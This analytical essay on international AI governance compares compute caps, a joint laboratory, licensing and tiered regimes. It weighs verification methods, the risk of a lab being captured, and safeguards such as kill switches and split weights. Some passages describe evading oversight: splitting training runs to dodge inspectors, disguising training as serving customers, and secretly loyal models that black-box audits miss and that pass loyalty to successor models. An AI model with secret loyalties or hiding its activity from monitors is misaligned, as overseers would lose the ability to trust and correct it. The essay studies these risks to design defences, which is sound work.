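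Some results are safer to share. A test for deception would help Birch check its own models without making larger ones cheaper to train. Finished medicines and materials would reveal little about how the AI worked. For training methods, the treaty could lower the cap with each release. If a method were three times as efficient, national laboratories would receive it on the day their cap fell by two-thirds. Their models would be no more capable, but they would cost less. If a method leaked, the parties would have no time to lower the cap first.

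### Why should anyone be exempt?

Critics of exempting MAGIC from the cap argue that if nobody knows how to control much more powerful AI, its international staff does not know either. They add that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC should not do so either. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that requires every country to trust a special group.

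Scher and colleagues take the stricter course of giving no joint laboratory a standing exemption in their agreement. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Someone who accepts that argument should not expect better management to make superintelligence safe.

For anyone less certain, the best reply is that the danger of a training run depends partly on who runs it and what they do next. A laboratory with no rival can double its training compute, study the result for a year, and stop if something looks wrong. At that pace, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than three years. Four competitors could not wait that long without risking being overtaken. This avoids the dilemma, because the cap might need to be lower for them than for a laboratory that could stop.

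Fewer laboratories also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each run above the cap has an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster. Four laboratories each doing two such runs a year would have a 55 per cent chance of causing a disaster within five years. One laboratory doing a single run a year would have a chance of just under 10 per cent, even if it were no more careful. But with no runs above the cap, this risk would be zero.

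So the reply justifies having one laboratory rather than four, but to justify having any, supporters must also show that the research is worth the remaining risk. They can argue that some faults appear only in larger models, so researchers under a universal ban might never learn enough to end it safely. It is an open question how much researchers could learn below the cap, and the answer probably matters more here than who owns the laboratory.

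The exemption would be easier to defend if it had a limit of its own. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, has four tiers:

- Low-risk AI needs no international regulation.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
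- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

The last tier would also bind the joint laboratory, which answers most of the objection. MAGIC's duty to stop unless it has proof of safety is a similar limit, but under *Taking control* MAGIC would also set and update the thresholds. A separate ceiling that the laboratory could raise only with the consent of both Aldia and Boria would be a stronger safeguard. If the two governments disagreed, the work would stop.

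### Breaking out of the lower tier

Ash and Birch would keep the staff and chips needed to exceed their limits, as they would under a universal cap, and a joint laboratory could make this danger worse. If Boria sent 200 scientists to the laboratory and later left the treaty, the scientists might return knowing how to train models that Birch had never been allowed to build.

Denying chips to a violator would work too slowly to prevent this. Under Belfield's agreement, Boria would lose future chip imports, but its existing chips would keep working. In the first year, the number of chips a state already holds matters much more than whether it can buy new ones.

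*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes shared computing sites that would address this. The organisation running them would at first make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which put French and West German heavy industry under common rules in the 1950s. National companies could rent time at the sites for permitted work. If Boria left, its scientists would go home to a much smaller stock of chips.

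Even without shared facilities, the tiered regime has some advantages over a strict monopoly. If governments closed their leading companies, staff might drift into secret projects, whereas licensed companies would give them lawful work in places inspectors already knew about. Aldia and Boria would also have profitable industries to lose by breaking the rules. A state that broke out of the agreement would start behind a joint laboratory with better models, so it could not be confident of overtaking everyone.

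The other members would still have to act quickly. *Taking control* proposes an emergency system that can detect a danger, alert officials and halt training or withdraw a model. Regulators would practise every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. These drills would show how long a cooperative company takes to respond, but would reveal much less about a government that had decided to cheat and told its data centres to ignore calls to shut down.

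The best reply to the breakout objection is therefore to limit the chips each state holds and put the rest in shared facilities. That would make the regime safer but leave national developers a smaller role. A state that agreed to move most of its chips abroad would give up much of the independence that made a tiered regime more attractive than a monopoly.

### The Enterprise that never mined

States have already tried to combine a joint operator with licensed national ones. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared deep-seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. An International Seabed Authority would license states and companies to mine them, and the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, would work alongside the licensees.

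The negotiators knew that the Enterprise would start without money, technology or sites, so they gave it a claim on operators that had them. Each applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one half to the applicant and reserve the other for the Enterprise or developing countries, so operators had to pay for surveys that a competitor could use.

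President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because he objected to the forced transfer of technology. Britain and West Germany also stayed out, and almost all of the first 60 ratifications came from developing countries. The convention was about to take effect without most of the states able to mine the deep seabed. In 1994, governments adopted a second agreement that kept the Enterprise but removed most of its advantages.

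| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members had to finance its first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees | No duty to finance a mine |
| Technology | Operators had to sell it their technology on fair terms if it could not buy it elsewhere | It must buy on the open market or obtain technology through joint ventures |
| First operations | It could mine independently | It must begin with joint ventures |
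| Reserved sites | Kept for the Enterprise or developing countries | Still reserved, but the company that surveyed a site gets the first offer of a joint venture there |

The Enterprise has never opened a mine. Until it could operate independently, the Authority's secretariat was to do its work. In 2012, the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals proposed a joint venture, but the Authority's council thought it was too early for the Enterprise to begin. Two companies, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, obtained contracts to explore reserved areas, and both companies now belong to another Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine under US law instead, since the United States had never ratified the convention.

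Poor commercial prospects are partly to blame. Metal prices were lower than early investors had hoped, and by 2025 nobody else had mined the deep seabed commercially either. The Enterprise might have failed even with its original privileges, so its history is better evidence about what powerful states will accept than about whether a joint operator can do the work.

Unlike the Enterprise, a joint AI laboratory would face no competition from licensed developers above the cap. But this advantage would matter little if the laboratory had no chips or experienced staff when the treaty took effect. Ash and Birch would have both, and their governments might resist handing them over, just as the US government resisted sharing mining technology. Belfield's pilot project is therefore a sensible precaution. Aldia and Boria could go further by starting the cap and the laboratory at the same time, when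 the laboratory already has its first chips and several years of funding.

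## Estimating what must be verified under each regime

Before Aldia tells Ash to stop training larger models, it will want to know that Birch has stopped too. How much inspectors must find out to reassure Aldia depends on the regime. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks. Suppose that Birch, working under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, declares one new model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to check that:

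- Birch trained the model in the way it declared.
- The model, its data and its code meet any rules the treaty sets for them.
- The rest of the computing at Birch's known data centres went on lawful work.
- Boria has no hidden data centres, and nobody there has scattered enough chips around the country to break the cap.

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of forbidden runs at known data centres but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, Boria would hide its run, and the real detection rate would be 30 per cent. Every treaty-based regime bans outsiders, so they all need a search for hidden chips. The regimes differ mainly in what inspectors must do at known sites.

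### What inspectors must establish

| Regime | About national developers | About the joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | That none of them does frontier training | What it trains, who can copy the weights, and whether it stops when its members tell it to |
| Compute cap | How much computing each site used, and for what | No such laboratory |
| Licensing | Whether their safety and security work is good enough | No such laboratory |
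| Mutual deterrence | How close a rival is to a decisive advantage, without the rival's consent | No such laboratory |
| Tiered regime | That they obey the cap, and the licences where these apply | The same as for a monopoly, and which of its methods reach national developers |

Verifying a cap is largely a matter of accounting. Inspectors need to know how many chips there are and what they were used for, because most chips that serve customers can also train models. If the agreement also limits research, inspectors have to monitor people too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* allows for a ban on work that threatens the verification system itself. Under such a ban, a mathematician who found a way to disguise training as serving customers might break the agreement without using a data centre.

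Plan A, a proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would require most of this at once. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Inspectors would have to keep counting chips throughout the pause, because any added would shorten the time a secret project needed.

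Under a licence, inspectors must judge whether Birch's tests are good enough to have found a danger and whether its security is good enough to stop a determined thief. Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits. At the highest level, auditors arrive at short notice, take apart samples of hardware and monitor continuously for deliberate deception. The scale's creators say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but rival governments would probably want it. A laboratory could also hand over a weaker model for testing, so inspectors would need proof that customers were using the model they tested.

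The United States and China would start from different inspection practices. Amodei has proposed putting an outside evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access to training as an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public, but their rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

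A licensing regime can exempt armed forces, though this leaves a gap in its coverage. A monopoly or a cap has to include them, because a forbidden training run is just as dangerous in an army's data centre. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to see the data centres where an army builds its models, but not its weapons. Some generals would still find that intrusive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules for AI-enabled weapons as the hardest of all to verify, even after five years of serious preparation. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

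Under mutual deterrence, neither country has to admit inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Without an agreement, Boria has only the first group, which includes satellites and spying. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show roughly what a rival is doing, including its investment in chips and power, but are unlikely to reliably track what the chips are computing. Boria could count Ash's data centres from space and still not know whether the machines inside were answering customers' questions or doing AI research.

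In a tiered regime, inspectors would track compute against the cap, decide license applications for any middle band, and monitor the joint laboratory. They would also have to find out which of the laboratory's methods had leaked, since better methods would let developers build more capable systems with the same chips.

### Why a lower cap costs more to verify

The size of the forbidden run affects the inspectors' workload at least as much as the choice of regime. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In a large training run it might average 40 per cent of that, partly because chips wait for data from each other. At that rate, each chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

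The table gives the largest number of separate clusters that a country with 10 million of these chips could build if each cluster were just big enough to do the run alone.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Largest possible number of such clusters | Share of a data centre with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 350,000 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3,500 | 3% |
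| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 350 | 29% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 35 | More than all of it |

The real number of sites would be much smaller, because owners keep many of their chips in large data centres. But a cheat can choose where to put its chips, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work warns that watching only large data centres would push illegal training into small ones. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though these models are small by frontier standards.

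A higher cap makes violations easier to detect, even if a cheat spreads a run across many small sites. To do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, Boria would need 100 sites with 290 chips each. If inspectors had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. To do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, Boria would need only one site, which inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of finding. If Boria took a year over the smaller run, it would need only about 80 chips.

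A low cap also requires inspectors to account for computing more accurately at the largest sites. Suppose they can account for a data centre's computing to within 5 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. Those chips could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is a sixth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for 17 runs of 10²⁴. To rule out even one run of 10²⁴, inspectors would need an error of less than 0.3 per cent.

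Baker and colleagues limit their study to workloads that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They explain that checking smaller uses would intrude on less powerful computers, perhaps including consumer hardware, and would need more precise methods. The 10²⁴ FLOP caps proposed for MAGIC and by MIRI are below that range. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking only uses of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical, which is about the scale of the 10²⁷ FLOP limits that Aguirre and MacAskill propose.

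Small runs are also hard to notice from outside. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides a run of that size by dividing it into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP, each about the size at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, but it would permit models that the stricter cap is meant to prevent. Governments that believe danger begins at 10²⁴ would have to pay for the extra inspections or accept a larger chance of missing a violation.

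### What is possible now

Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of verification:

- Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips did.
- Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure things such as power use, so that inspectors could check that the declared work added up to the total.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations privately.
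- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared activity.

Separate layers are useful because a cheat has to evade all of them. If three layers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. Governments could start the three layers that rely on people after relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work. If a violation needs only a few loyal staff, inspectors have few people to interview. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, had not yet gone through formal peer review.

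Harack and colleagues are more specific about timing. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their main idea would let Birch prove that it obeyed a rule without showing Aldia its code or model:

1. While Birch trains, equipment in its data centre produces a short code that fits only the exact data, program and model that Birch used. The code reveals nothing about them.
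2. Birch later takes the full records to a neutral data centre, which Aldia and Boria have both inspected and continue to monitor.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the code, then run tests that both countries have approved.
4. Only the result, such as whether the run stayed under the cap, leaves the building.

The equipment in the first step could be the AI chips themselves. Recent chips such as the H100 have a feature called confidential computing, which protects a calculation from the machine's owner. But Ansari points out that current versions do not support work spread across many chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The equipment could also be new devices installed in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, though they say doing so at scale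 needs more research. A year later, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still presented only a schematic design, and it leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

Licensing would gain less from this system than a cap would. A computer can add up FLOP and report whether the total is too high, but judging whether a safety plan is adequate may take a person, whose memory can't be wiped afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors at the neutral site might report only a yes or no for each judgement. Those who saw very sensitive material might have to avoid certain employers for years or, in an extreme case, live in isolation.

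Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms gives a longer timetable. He rates physical inspections, export controls and rough monitoring of electricity use as ready now. A treaty between many states would depend most on meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches. All three still need basic development. For mechanisms built into chips, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of research, followed by four more years to replace enough of the world's chips. Work that began in April 2026, when the survey appeared, would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Ansari based the readiness ratings on his own reading of published research, so secret work may be further along.

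His timetable is compatible with the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate, because they rely mainly on devices outside the chip, which can be installed without waiting for a new generation of chips. Their estimate seems plausible if governments make a serious effort, but it depends on equipment that nobody has tested at the scale of a frontier data centre against a government trying to cheat. Programs that recognise AI training by its use of power and bandwidth have reached 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative users, but Ansari found no systematic test in which users tried to disguise their work. Researchers have begun to prepare for one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings of the electric current in Nvidia's H200 chips, including some in which training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

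Until such methods work, counting is the task inspectors can do best. MIRI thinks inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Software that times signals from a chip to several dozen known servers could confirm roughly where the chip is. Ansari cites an estimate that running this network of servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, although the signals would need better protection against tampering.

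A treaty that had to start next year should therefore limit things that inspectors can count. Aldia and Boria could agree on how many chips each may hold and where, or limit how many may have fast connections to each other. Harack and colleagues call this a blunt approach. It reveals few secrets, but it slows harmless work and makes large training runs slower and more expensive without preventing them. The parties could add a cap on each training run, and later common safety standards, as inspectors became able to check them.

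### Is a monopoly the easiest to verify?

The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 expected a monopoly to make inspection much simpler, but the ratings by Harack and colleagues don't support the same conclusion for AI. They think a project in which states pool resources could be verified today, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they contributed. That rating covers only the project. An agreement to develop the riskiest AI in a single project also includes, in their description, a ban on everyone else and broad regulation to make sure that the project has no significant competitors. A joint monopoly therefore needs the checks on data centres that they consider impossible today.

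Those checks would be simpler than the ones for licensing, but only because a monopoly sets a flat limit. A universal cap at the same level would simplify them just as much. Under either regime, inspectors would have to confirm that no one was doing a forbidden run on the chips the four laboratories kept for their customers.

A monopoly's compute limit may matter more for verification than the monopoly itself. MacAskill's project would have to find forbidden runs that need about 290,000 chips for 100 days, while MAGIC would have to find runs that need only 290 chips for the same period. MacAskill's limit would therefore be far easier to verify than a universal cap at 10²⁴, but MAGIC's would be no easier. MacAskill's narrower ban, which covers only large runs with dangerous aims, would lose much of this advantage because inspectors would have to examine the data, code and test results of every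 large run, much as they would for a licence.

A stricter monopoly could be simpler to verify than any cap. If outsiders could run finished general-purpose models but not train any, inspectors would only have to check whether training was happening, not how much. MIRI suggests developing chips designed so that they can run models but not train them. Ordinary data centres filled with such chips would need much less monitoring. But those chips do not exist yet, and companies would still want chips that can train the medical and industrial tools that most proposals allow.

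Members must also check the joint laboratory, a task that a universal cap avoids. They would have some advantages over inspectors arriving at an existing company, because they could place their own staff in the laboratory and build monitoring equipment into its data centres from the start. Those advantages would be smaller in MacAskill's design, where an American company might do the work and half of the computing power would be in the United States. The other members would then face much the same difficulties as Boria's inspectors at Ash. Even in a purpose-built laboratory, inspectors could miss a theft of the weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

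Shared data centres would reduce the verification work more. If Aldia and Boria moved 8 million of the 10 million chips in the earlier example to neutral sites, the remaining 2 million could fill at most 7,000 clusters of 290 chips, down from 35,000. The two governments could do this under either a cap or a joint monopoly.

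## Preventing capture and concentrated power

Moving most of the world's advanced chips to shared sites would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also give whoever controlled the sites far more AI than anyone else. Under a joint monopoly, whoever controlled the sites would also hold the only frontier models. The host government, managers or contractor could use those models against the states that had paid for them.

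### Why the first AGI developer might end up governing

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain how a laboratory could gain power over governments. By default, the project's governing board would make the final decision about which values and instructions an AGI follows. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control a system far ahead of any other. The board might then be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. It could choose to give power back, for instance by handing the model weights to other leaders, but nobody could force it to.

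MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much of that progress the project can make without outside suppliers. They think a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. Those threats would work less well against a coalition that included the chip suppliers, so joint ownership adds internal checks but weakens some outside ones.

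They still prefer a coalition of democracies, and use a calculation to show why. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic control. If four leaders must all agree before the project can become autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

This assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but authoritarian movements can spread between allied countries. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a political shift that raises each leader's chance of wanting autocratic control to 60 per cent, while the overall average stays at 20. The chance that all four want it is then about 0.75 per cent, which is nearly five times higher than if their intentions were independent, but still small. A bigger problem is that the calculation applies only if all four leaders must agree. If one government can decide alone, the chance is 20 per cent again.

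### How someone could capture the laboratory

The host state has the simplest way to capture the project. If the main data centre is in Aldia, Aldia's soldiers could enter it, remove the foreign staff and keep using the machines. Aldia would be most tempted just after the project had built AGI, when Aldia no longer needed its partners' money or chips.

Insiders could seize control without soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. The report describes three dangers:

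- The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone could secretly train a system to serve their interests while it appeared to serve everyone.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A joint monopoly makes exclusive access to the most advanced AI more likely, because no outside laboratory has a comparable system. The joint laboratory's director might need only a few colleagues and control of the computers to seize power.

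A contractor could gain power more gradually. If Ash built the joint system, Ash's engineers would know best how to train and repair it. Even if the member governments owned every chip, they might be unable to dismiss Ash without stopping work for months. Intelsat depended similarly on its American manager, COMSAT. Ash could also share information with Aldia's government and withhold it from Boria's. Hiring Beech to check Ash's work would give the members a second source of expertise, though Ash would resist showing its methods to a competitor.

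Secret loyalties could help any of these groups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* distinguishes them from backdoors. A backdoor makes a model take a covert action when a trigger appears, whereas a model with a secret loyalty looks for opportunities to help its favoured person or organisation. IAPS's *AI Integrity* reports that more than 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI every day, so such a model could influence many decisions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to models it helps build.

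Auditors may miss such a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits of models' behaviour detected few of the loyalties that researchers had planted, while monitoring the training data worked much better. Members should therefore insist on seeing the training data as well as testing the finished model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists detecting and removing these loyalties after training as an open problem.

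The auditors also need an incentive to look for a model's loyalties. FAI argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to find a model that favours an AI company, but none to find one that favours the executive itself. All the institutions that can currently evaluate frontier models belong to that branch. A joint project has an advantage because Boria's auditors would be very keen to find any loyalty to Aldia's president in the model.

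### Who can outvote whom

Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill's proposal, would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity. Forethought's version of the plan requires a simple majority for most decisions. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

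The table assumes that countries own all the shares and that every share carries a vote.

| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major | The United States and at least five other founders, with enough further votes to reach two-thirds | The United States; any four founders; or any countries with more than a third of the votes |

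If the eight smaller founders split their combined share equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent. The United States and five of them would have 61.4 per cent, so they would need another 5.3 points from other countries to pass a major decision. All nine founders together would have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than required.

The condition on founders gives the smaller ones much more power than their shares suggest. Any four of them, with about 7.5 per cent of the votes, could stop the project from deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty. China could buy the entire 23 per cent, more than the eight smaller founders own combined, and still be unable to block anything without help from one of them. Even if every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 per cent, just short of a veto.

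Companies' shares carry no votes, so each share a company later buys increases everyone else's voting power, and the United States gains the most.

| Equity held by companies | US share of votes | US share if countries in good standing cannot vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 11.5% | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Once companies own 22 per cent of the equity, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would also have two-thirds on the first day, before anyone had bought the later shares. The last column leaves out the votes of countries in good standing, because the plan does not make clear whether they can vote. The plan distributes votes by equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Without the votes of countries in good standing, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies owned 12 per cent.

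The United States would then need only the agreement of five other founders. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the condition on founders. Under that wording, the United States would not need any ally's agreement to choose the contractor, decide which values the AI must follow, or amend the treaty.

This looks like a drafting mistake, and the negotiators could correct it by restoring the condition. They could also require two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. If companies held 23 per cent, the United States would then need 14.7 of the 25 points that other countries held. The eight smaller founders could block a major decision by voting together.

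The list of major decisions has a more serious gap. It includes when to deploy a model, but it is unclear whether this covers use inside the project. If it does not, the United States could decide alone to use millions of copies for AI research or cyberattacks. The other founders could still veto selling the model to the public, but that veto might matter much less by then.

### Whether kill switches and split weights would stop the host

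Votes also offer little protection if the host ignores them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so MacAskill relies on kill switches and on splitting the encrypted model weights, which could be decrypted only if six of the nine founders agreed.

A kill switch that works by sending a signal is easy to defeat, because Aldia's soldiers could cut the cables before entering the building. A better design would make the chips stop unless the founders renewed their permission, perhaps once a day. Cutting the cables would then shut the site down within a day. But Aldia would still have the chips and could try to alter them, possibly with help from Ash's engineers. Kill switches of this kind are not ready yet.

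Giving everyone a switch creates a risk that someone will use it by mistake or for blackmail. If each of nine leaders had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 8.6 per cent in any one year and 60 per cent over ten years. A switch that paused the machines would do less harm than one that destroyed them, and leaders might be more willing to use it against a real seizure.

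MacAskill concedes in the footnotes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the plan, that the United States might refuse these switches. Alternatively, each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The United States would accept this more easily because it is a weaker check. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would own 78 per cent of them and keep those even if every other founder destroyed its share.

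Split weights rely on a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which MacAskill suggests. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people. If any two of them should be able to recover the key, the developer draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can then use their points to draw the line and read off the key. One person learns nothing about the key, because countless lines pass through a single point. To require six of nine founders, the developer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

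The encryption is mathematically sound, but it protects a model only while nobody is using it. The chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question or continue training, and whoever controls the site can try to copy them then. Somebody also has to encrypt the weights, and if the contractor kept an unencrypted copy, the founders might never find out.

The two safeguards could fail together. A finished model can run on just a few chips. If Aldia copied the weights to an army data centre before seizing the site, it could still run the model after its partners destroyed every chip the project owned. Even without a copy, Aldia might retrain the model. If the original run had taken three months on all the project's chips, retraining would take six months on half of them.

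Kill switches could therefore do most to deter a seizure while the project is still building AGI and the host needs its partners' data centres to finish. They would do little once a finished model had left the site. The members could make secret copying harder by staffing every site with people from several countries, limiting how much data can leave the building, and keeping the weights encrypted whenever the model is idle.

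### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought research note, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their frontier laboratories. They examine how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power, and find a clear effect only on the concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but the added benefit may be small because regulation could restrain them without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and some customers prefer safer products.

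Merging Western AI projects would combine their computing power, which might give the West a larger lead over China and therefore more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American government would also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time if it had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

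A single project would concentrate power in three ways. It would have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the US government, because a president has more time to deal with one project than with five. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a treaty or law could require outside checks, but ask what would stop a project that already had enormous power from ignoring them. Competing companies must sell good products to survive, and that pressure is harder to escape than a policy.

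A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the private sector may be unable to secure very powerful AI, but governments could help several companies as well as one.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and say their guess could be wrong if that danger outweighs the danger of concentrated power, if several companies cannot be made secure, or if regulation cannot stop Western companies from racing. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, a single project or several, is large and matters more than the number of projects.

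Most of their argument applies to Intelsat for AGI if China stays out. The other founders would add some oversight, but they might hesitate to use a veto because they rely on the United States for defence.

A project that Aldia and Boria owned together would remove the main reason to expect a faster race with China, and neither president could direct it alone. But in one respect the worry about concentrated power would be stronger, because no other laboratory in the world would be comparable. Outsiders would have to rely on the two governments distrusting each other enough to monitor each other.

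### A network without a single point of failure

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposes that laboratories spread across several democracies develop AI that can defend humanity against rogue AI systems, meaning dangerous ones that people no longer control. The laboratories would be independent non-profits funded mostly by governments. They would share their results with each other but keep many of them from the public, since publishing a defence would help attackers get round it.

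Bengio's main argument is that no single failure should decide the outcome. If one of the democracies became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of similar strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, several good systems could oppose it. Different groups would also try different ideas, and he expects mild competition between them to help the research. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. Its rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance.

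The network would reduce the reward for seizing a laboratory. If Aldia seized the laboratory on its territory, it would gain a system that its partners could match. Under a monopoly, the same seizure might give Aldia the only such system in the world.

But more laboratories also mean more chances of an accident or theft. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent, but the chance that three or more fail is only about 0.1 per cent. The network is therefore much safer than a single laboratory if the remaining laboratories can contain a failure, and much more dangerous if one failure can cause a catastrophe.

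Containment seems more plausible against a greedy government than against a superintelligence that can act before anyone notices. Containment might also fail if attacking is easier than defending. For example, if one laboratory released a pathogen, the other four might not be able to protect everyone in time.

The failures might not be independent either. Laboratories that share training methods could share an undetected fault, and a secretly loyal model could spread its loyalty if all the laboratories used it to build their next systems. Bengio's umbrella organisation could become a single point of failure if it controlled the pooled computers. The laboratories would be safer if each kept its own computers and checked important results by a different method.

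### Who holds power under a cap or licence

A compute cap would limit how far any laboratory could get ahead by buying chips, so insiders at Ash would be less likely to have AI that nobody else could match. Birch and Beech would have experts who might recognise what Ash was doing, and reasons to expose it. Ash's managers could still give their best model secret instructions.

If only Aldia and Boria wrote the rules, two dominant governments might simply replace one dominant laboratory. The vetoes in the MIRI draft protect the United States and China from each other, but offer little protection to countries without a frontier laboratory. Bengio warns that research on general-purpose AI is already concentrated in a few Western countries and China, which could make much of the world more dependent on them. The two governments could also agree to exempt their own security services while holding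 everyone else to the cap.

Giving other countries seats on the governing council would help if their votes could affect decisions. For example, if three of ten other members had to approve any exemption or increase in the cap, Aldia and Boria could no longer relax the rules in private, although they might still win votes by offering chips or aid. Existing limits should stay in force without a vote, because a requirement to renew them would give each of the other members a chance to demand favours.

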